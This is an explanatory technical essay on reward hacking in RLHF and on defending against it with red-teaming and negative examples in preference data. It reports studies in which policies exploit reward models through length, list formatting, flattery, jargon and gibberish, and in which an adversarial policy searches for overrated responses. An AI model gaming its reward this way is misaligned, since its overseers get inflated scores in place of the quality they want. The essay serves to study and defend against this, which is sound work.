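# Red-Teaming and Negative Examples in Preference Data as Defences Against Reward Hacking

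## What is reward hacking, and why does ordinary preference data leave room for it?

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. In language models it arises mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers in place of a person. They then train the language model, called the policy, to give answers that score higher. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, some poor answers score well, and the policy can learn to produce them.

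One family of defences changes the preference data. Developers search for poor answers that the reward model scores highly, which is a form of red-teaming, and add them to the training pairs as negative examples, or answers to reject. How much this can achieve depends on where the reward model's errors come from.

### From a preference pair to a policy

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One response explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Another makes only general claims about weight, health and well-being. A labeller who wants information marks the specific answer as chosen. The pair doesn't record why the labeller chose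 that answer or how much better it is.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the three steps that RLHF usually follows. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect people's choices between them, and train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to change the fine-tuned model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

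The reward model learns by reducing the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. For a single pair the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for a response y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would choose y⁺. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

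The formula uses only the differences between the scores of paired responses. If no pair contains a certain kind of response, the loss does not directly constrain its score. The reward model still scores it by generalising from its training data.

The policy then trains towards a second objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is its starting point. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score over prompts and the responses the policy generates. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and it is measured in nats. The positive number β sets how much each nat counts against the policy, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses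 close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact ideal solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) begins its analysis from that solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.5, scoring two points above another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by e⁴, or about 55, whether the two points reflect quality or a scoring mistake.

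### When a score counts as hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A true reward function and its proxy are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning both other rooms earns 0, although the owner would value the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though this proxy still ignores the kitchen.

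Such harmless simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two functions rates all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their second theorem, under which a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, given a mild geometric condition. This result offers limited reassurance about language models, because their training moves through a continuum of policies.

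The definition is strict because a harmful change only has to exist, even though training may never make it. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is based on the outcome of optimisation instead. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if optimising it yields a policy worse than the reference. Experiments on language models mostly use a test that falls between the two, which is whether the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

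### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Applying that test requires a measure of true quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, served as the trusted measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as chosen. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

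They did so in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Both gave the same picture. The proxy score went on climbing, while the gold reward rose, reached a peak and declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold reward with two short formulas:

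best-of-n: gold = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly hacking reduces it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to accurately predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward held up for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A stronger KL penalty ended the run at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

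*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for gold reward.

Later work has revised the account of how the amount of data matters. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy could deliver grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises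 the square-root-log term only from 2.53 to 3.55. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well for their smallest proxy, so the steeply diminishing return is more certain than the exact form.

### Where the errors come from

Ordinary preference data leaves room for reward hacking partly because it becomes outdated. The pairs come from the fine-tuned model at the start of training, and the policy then moves away from it. Ackermann and colleagues show that this shift matters even with unlimited data. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will learn the best fit for the responses in its pairs, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length even when longer answers are no longer better. Fresh comparisons from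 the current policy help, but only to a point. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), hacking shrank with each new round of data collection, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Other errors come from features in the original data that merely accompany quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by rewarding list formatting itself. They also rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), keeping the rest as close as they could, and had both reward models and people judge the same pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was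 only about 15% for lists, because people liked them too, but exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

Agreement with the user is a harder case, because the labellers themselves may be the source of the error. If they tend to favour answers that confirm a mistaken belief, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will reward the confirmation. Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Light optimisation does so if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and best-of-n does so if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest scores. If the policy almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify. The gold-and-proxy experiment cannot show any of this, because the gold model's labels are correct by construction.

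Stale data and accompanying features would do little damage if responses came at random. But the policy trains on the score, which amounts to searching for responses that the reward model overrates. If the reward model underrates a good answer, training produces fewer answers of that kind, but if it overrates a bad one, a policy that pursues the highest score can learn to output it (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*). Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find overrated responses, and got high scores from leading reward models for text without punctuation and for answers with random text in the middle.

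### A worked example: the best of 16

The effect of selection is easiest to see with the errors reduced to pure chance. Let

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

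Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the winner's expected quality is 1.25. Someone who could see quality directly would have picked a response worth 1.77 on average. In general, quality's share of the winning score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, that share would drop to one fifth, and the winning score would average 3.95, of which 0.79 would be quality.

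More sampling widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises. With 1,000 responses, the highest score averages 4.58 and the quality of that response averages 2.29. Gao and colleagues point out that quality never falls under these assumptions, so something else must explain the falling half of their curves. They attribute most of the fall to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data.

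The errors may instead have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors, though still rare, are much more common than the normal distribution allows. The highest score will then usually belong to a response with an enormous error and unremarkable quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the tail of the error is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. In the example it would return to 0, so selection would not improve quality at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this useless kind of over-optimisation from a harmful kind, in which quality falls as the score rises.

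Harm in that sense can arise when the large errors occur specifically on bad responses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a toy case in which one unsafe class makes up 1% of the candidates and passes a safety filter. Its true reward is 0.2, against 0.8 for safe responses, but its scores have a much heavier upper tail. The unsafe class accounts for 2.3% of selections with a single candidate and 99.96% with 8,192 candidates, while the average true reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

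Ordinary normal distributions can produce the same turn if bad responses vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. When n is small, the higher average of the correct answers decides it. When n is large, the wider spread of the wrong answers does. The crossover comes at roughly

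n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

so that a lead of 1.5 points in the mean and a disadvantage of 0.5 in spread put it at about 90 responses. Yano and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average, and wrong answers often had the larger variance.

This seems a more pressing worry than truly heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, though their reassuring theorems also assume that error is independent of quality, which they concede is probably false. Where heavy tails do occur, the KL penalty gives little protection. For example, a worthless response might score 1,000 and appear once in 100,000 samples from the starting policy. Raising its frequency to once in 1,000 adds about one point to the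 average score but less than 0.005 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-16 sampling adds up to 1.84 nats.

The KL penalty can also be too restrictive, because it applies to every departure from the starting policy, including good ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that it may be unnecessary if the reward model tends to err by scoring responses too low. They trained a policy on a summarisation task with such a reward model and no penalty, and it performed well despite a large KL divergence.

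### What red-teaming looks for

Red-teaming here can target either the policy or the reward model. An adversarial prompt is an input written to elicit bad behaviour from the policy, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. An adversarial response is a poor response that the reward model scores highly. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack on the reward model as successful when it produces two responses to the same prompt that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders.

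A policy may pass a test of adversarial prompts by refusing every dangerous request, while its reward model still gives top scores to adversarial responses, such as gibberish, that the policy has not yet produced. Longer training may lead the policy to produce them. An adversarial response can be used directly in a preference pair as the rejected answer, beside a sound answer to the same prompt, but for an adversarial prompt someone still has to obtain responses and decide which is better.

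Negative examples might help more than the same number of ordinary pairs. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues derive assumes comparisons chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. A pair built around a known mistake uses some of that knowledge, and it adds a training signal where the loss would otherwise have had none.

However, it does so for only one mistake or one kind of mistake, which raises the question of how much of the range of possible exploits the training examples or tests cover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes padding, flattery and invented reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between score and quality, so preventing one may leave the others available. The 2024 experiments on DPO and similar methods point to this risk, since adding a length correction to the training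 objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may even have made it worse.

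## What does a rejected example teach a reward model or a policy?

A rejected response affects a reward model only through comparison with the chosen response in its pair. The strength of the effect depends on how the model already scores the two responses, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss gives the exact relation.

### How much each pair counts

Let d be the margin, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(d). The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to d equal to −(1 − σ(d)). The chain rule then gives the gradient for the reward model's parameters:

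∇loss = −(1 − σ(d)) · ( ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) )

Each training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Each pair is weighted by 1 − σ(d), where σ(d) is the probability that the reward model already gives to the labelled order.

If the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 4, the weight is 0.018. If it ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 2, the weight is 0.88, about 49 times as much. An adversarial response that outscores a sound answer therefore gets nearly the full weight, while an obviously bad answer that already scores far below the chosen one changes almost nothing.

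The weight measures how strongly the reward model's ranking conflicts with the label, whether or not the label is right. If a labeller marks the worse response as chosen and the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 4, the weight is 0.98. A search for examples that the reward model ranks against their labels will therefore find labelling mistakes as well as real exploits.

The gradient also contains the difference between ∇r(x, y⁺) and ∇r(x, y⁻), which is small when the reward model represents the two responses in nearly the same way. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) examined pairs with almost equal margins and found that updates grew with the distance between the two representations. In the reward model's final layer, the size of the update is exactly proportional to this distance when the margin is fixed. Matched pairs are alike by design, so they tend to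 produce small updates even when the reward model ranks them wrongly.

Xie and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average. They trained two base models on two datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, where a single mistake often separates the two answers, rose by about 3 to 8 points, and the average over all categories rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

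### A worked example: quality and length

A reward model usually consists of a language model that turns the prompt and response into a vector, followed by a single linear layer that turns the vector into a score, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Suppose the vector has only two entries:

score = a · quality + b · length

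Suppose also that in every training pair the chosen response is one unit better and one unit longer. The margin is then a + b, and the loss depends only on this sum. The table compares three settings of the weights on these pairs and on a new pair in which the better response is one unit shorter.

| a | b | Margin when the better response is longer | Margin when the better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
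| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

All three settings have the same loss on the original pairs, 0.05, even though one ignores quality. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the settings. Training that starts from a = b = 0 raises both weights equally and ends at the setting in the middle row.

The new pair has a margin of a − b, so ranking it correctly requires a > b. That rules out the middle and bottom rows but does not force b to zero. With a = 2 and b = 1, the reward model ranks both kinds of pair correctly, yet a response that is one unit worse and three units longer still scores one point higher. A policy that can write at any length may well find such responses.

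How far b falls depends on how common the new pairs are. Suppose the weights start at zero and training proceeds in small steps until the margin on the original pairs reaches 4. If half of the pairs have a shorter better response, the weights end at a = 4 and b = 0. With one such pair in ten, they end at about a = 2.87 and b = 1.13, and with one in a hundred, at about a = 2.14 and b = 1.86. In the last case, the reward model ranks every training pair correctly but still gives length almost as much weight as quality.

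Real data can come close to the extreme case. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts judge generated text, the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. *JudgmentBench* then had the same annotators judge newly generated outputs with the length difference reversed. This still did not cleanly separate length from quality, because longer answers can contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count can change quality.

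Collecting more data of the same kind has also failed in practice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes simulated control tasks in which the learned reward was higher for a policy trained on it than for a more successful policy trained on the true reward. The problem persisted as the number of preference pairs grew from 780 to 52,326. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should instead collect data by deliberately varying features that usually occur together.

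If every new pair favours the shorter response, the pairs can overcorrect and make b, the weight on length, negative. The reward model will then give lower scores to answers that need to be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A better target, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) adopts for mathematics questions, is for length to have no effect on the score when correctness is the same.

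### Negatives that teach the wrong thing

The two-feature problem gets worse when the rejected response differs from the chosen one in many ways. If the rejected response is wrong, rude and badly formatted, while the chosen one is right, polite and tidy, learning any one of these differences is enough to lower the loss. The reward model may then rely on tone or layout and give a high score to a polite, tidy, wrong answer.

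Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, met a similar difficulty when they taught language models to decide when to stop questioning a patient and make a diagnosis. A model trained on ordinary examples could learn to stop simply because the conversation was long. They therefore paired each good stopping point with a nearly identical conversation in which a different last question and answer made stopping premature. They used supervised fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to preference pairs.

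Repeating one narrow type of negative has diminishing returns. Once the reward model ranks that type correctly by a margin of 4, a hundred more copies have a combined weight of 1.8, about the same as two new pairs that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 2. The copies may also share an incidental feature, such as a stock opening phrase. The reward model could then lower the loss just by penalising the phrase, and the same exploit would still work in different words.

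A rejected response may also be no worse than the chosen one. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asked for a single number to classify a text. The rejected response gave the correct number, 13, and a short explanation. The chosen response gave the same number, then added a string of unrelated problems, many answered wrongly. Such errors may be common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%.

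Random labelling mistakes harm the ranking less than these figures suggest. If a fraction ε of the labels on a clear-cut comparison flips at random, the margin that best fits the data is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at 10%, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. The margin shrinks as mistakes increase, but the order stays right until half the labels are wrong.

Experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) fit this pattern. Wu swapped up to 50% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The scores also became more closely tied to length as more labels were swapped. With half the labels swapped, choosing the best of 64 responses by score gave no improvement over a random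 choice, although the winning score kept rising with the number of responses.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly vanished, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Negative examples often involve pairs with small margins, so labelling errors in them can be especially harmful. If developers automatically reject every response of a certain type and most of those responses are good, the errors will not average out, and the reward model will learn the wrong order for that type.

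### Direct preference optimisation

In DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the rejected response acts on the policy itself. The method takes the ideal solution of the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

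loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The policy thus serves as its own reward model, and a response's reward is how much more likely it has become since training began. The weight of a pair is again one minus the probability of the labelled order. At the start π equals π₀, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, including those that expose a bad habit of the policy.

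Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises this loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. It multiplies each response's starting probability by

( probability of the response among chosen / probability among rejected )^(1/β)

and then rescales. With β = 0.1, a response that is twice as probable among the chosen as among the rejected has its starting probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. A modest imbalance in the data can therefore become a large one in the policy.

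### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. It falls by the same amount whether the chosen response gains one unit and the rejected one loses one, or the chosen response loses five and the rejected one loses seven. When the chosen responses become less likely while the loss falls, the probability must go to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and showed that the other responses can be the opposite of what the developers wanted.

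In their simplest test, they trained a model with about one billion parameters on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They trace this to the vectors that represent words in the model's output layer. Training favours words whose vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, which the subtraction removes. If "Never" is roughly a more emphatic "No", the difference points away from refusal and towards "Yes".

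The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model they were training, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above the other. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts.

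To find the pairs responsible, they measured how similar the two responses were inside the model. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen and rejected responses. The similarity score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

and a higher value predicts more displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but with a smaller gain in refusals. Overlap in wording was a poor guide: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

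These results complicate the use of matched pairs. For a reward model, a closely matched pair isolates the feature that matters but weakens the update. In DPO, it may also lower the probability of the good answer. Razin and colleagues suggest, however, that this displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where the probability may move to other acceptable answers.

A related problem arises when training keeps pushing down a response that is already very unlikely. Because probabilities must sum to one, other outputs have to gain what that response loses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) found that the model's most likely outputs gained at the expense of nearly everything else. In a model with 410 million parameters, DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90. The margin between them, which DPO is meant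 to increase, grew by 14.45, even though the average chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely. The size of this drop varied widely, and on the same dataset it was only 0.06 in log-probability for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Choosing and weighting negatives in DPO

Researchers disagree more about how much negatives matter than about how to treat them. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five levels of quality, then trained on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. When they always rejected the worst response, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response while always choosing the best one changed the win rate less, with results only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

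So a negative example needs to be paired with a good answer. The experiment provides less evidence about exploits, because its rejected responses were ordinary weaker answers and its tests did not measure reward hacking. Two policies trained on different kinds of negatives might improve equally on AlpacaEval but differ in how often they flatter the user.

Pairs of responses with very similar ratings seem hard to use. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split a dataset by the difference in rating between the two responses and found that the closest pairs led to slower training and weaker results. Models also learn little from absurdly bad answers. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes a filter for mathematics that removes broken and wildly wrong solutions. From about 600,000 solutions, it keeps about 10,000 pairs in which the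 rejected solution is moderately wrong.

Developers can also keep a pair but give its rejected response less weight in the loss. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's term by a factor that is close to 1 while the response is still fairly likely and shrinks as it becomes improbable. With this change, the chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In the 410-million-parameter model, the margin grew by only 8.5 to 8.9, but the chosen responses gained about 1.2 units, whereas before the change they had lost 11.90. Cal-DPO, an existing method that ties the rewards to fixed targets, achieved nearly as much without the factor. Two AI judges preferred the new method's answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but these covered only 30 prompts.

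A finer-grained remedy works on individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. DPO penalises every token of a rejected response, including correct steps that lead up to a mistake. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of likelihood displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether penalising each rejected token would also push the model away from chosen responses, and reduces the penalty where it would.

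They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. The weighted version averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for ordinary DPO. Its score was more than four points higher on one reasoning benchmark but 3.5 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference in average score was much larger when a small β let the policy move far from its starting point. At β = 0.002, ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached its best average, 47.82. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right tokens, not just from a milder penalty.

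The natural response to mislabelled pairs is to give some labels less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this by flipping known labels. The method left most pairs near full weight, and a flipped pair lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as a clean one. At every rate of flipping, the resulting policy beat even one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. However, a reward model judged the policies, so any bias in its scores could account for part of that win.

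## How are negative examples built from known weaknesses?

Once a developer knows that a reward model overrates some feature, they need to build preference pairs that correct this without teaching the model to rely on another irrelevant feature. The easiest way is to reuse answers already in the dataset instead of writing new ones.

### Answers to the wrong question

In ordinary preference data, both responses address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) targets features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. It does this by pairing responses with prompts they were not written for.

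Suppose the dataset has two answers to a prompt about the health benefits of exercise, and the recipe adds four more from two other prompts. One might be a guide to baking bread, with neat headings and bold type. The recipe ranks both exercise answers above it, including the one that labellers rejected, because it assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable attempt. If both responses in a pair come from other prompts, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 0.5. Six responses make 15 pairs, so each original pair yields 14 new ones, of which eight have a winner and six are ties.

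The eight pairs balance such features without anyone having to identify them. Suppose 10% of chosen responses, and no rejected ones, begin with "Sure, here is the response:". In the eight new pairs, the winner is the prompt's own chosen response four times and its own rejected response four times, so 5% of winners begin with the phrase. The losers are an equal mix of chosen and rejected responses from other prompts, so 5% of them do too. With the original pair included, 5.6% of winners and 4.4% of losers begin with the phrase, compared with 10% and 0% in the original pairs alone.

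Liu and colleagues planted this phrase in 10% of the chosen responses and trained one reward model on the ordinary pairs and another on the expanded set. They then added the phrase at random to a policy's answers. Best-of-n selection with the ordinary reward model favoured answers that had the phrase, and this preference was much weaker with the reward model trained on the expanded set.

The main experiment began with 700,000 pairs. Most of the new pairs were too easy, so the researchers sampled half of them and kept those on which a first reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2, which left about 1.7 million. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on difficult conversations (51.5% to 65.6%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). A policy trained by DPO on the new reward model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%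 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% when the labels came from the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.7%. An older method that only separates length from quality reached 48.3%, so much of the gain may come from correcting for length. Bukharin and colleagues also found the mismatched answers effective.

A reward model can reject an off-topic negative example, such as a guide to baking bread, by checking only the topic. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, used wrong responses that were closer to the prompt. For "What does RAM stand for in computing?", the wrong response is "Read-Only Memory", which correctly answers the same question about ROM. They built such tests from four datasets by pairing prompts with similar wording but different meanings.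 Reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way, picked the right response 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers themselves scored 82.8%, but on only 100 items.

### Paraphrases that should score alike

A reward model's score sometimes changes when the quality of the response does not, which leaves no worse response to reject. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, all meant to preserve which response was better. The transformations included adding quotation marks, introducing typing errors and putting the comment "# bad" after every line of code in both responses.

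One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one had it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that was originally most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

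The remedy was to train on paraphrases. For the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", the answer "Dolphin and shark" should score the same as "Shark and dolphin". Their training data had human ratings, so they used a squared error in place of the Bradley-Terry loss and added a penalty:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

Here s is the rating of response y, ỹ is a paraphrase of y written by the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and α is 10. A half-point gap between the ratings of a response and its paraphrase adds 2.5 to the loss, as much as missing the human rating by about 1.6 points. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary reward model and of one trained with the penalty.

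| RewardBench category | Original pairs, ordinary | Original pairs, with penalty | Transformed pairs, ordinary | Transformed pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy between the original and transformed pairs on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the reward model became less accurate on both sets, which they put down to the lack of safety examples in their training data. They consider accuracy on the transformed pairs the better measure, since reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark.

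It is also unclear whether the reward model learned about paraphrases specifically. On Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may simply have made the scores less sensitive to small changes of any kind. When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses, those picked by the model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons, but the judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases. None of the transformations targets a particular reward model, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks designed to do so to cause larger drops.

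### Changing one quality at a time

A reward model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score, so training on ties also requires pairs that show which differences should change the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of pair in a method called Crome. The responses in a causal pair differ in a quality that should affect the score, such as accuracy. Neutral pairs are labelled as ties because their responses differ only in ways that should not affect it.

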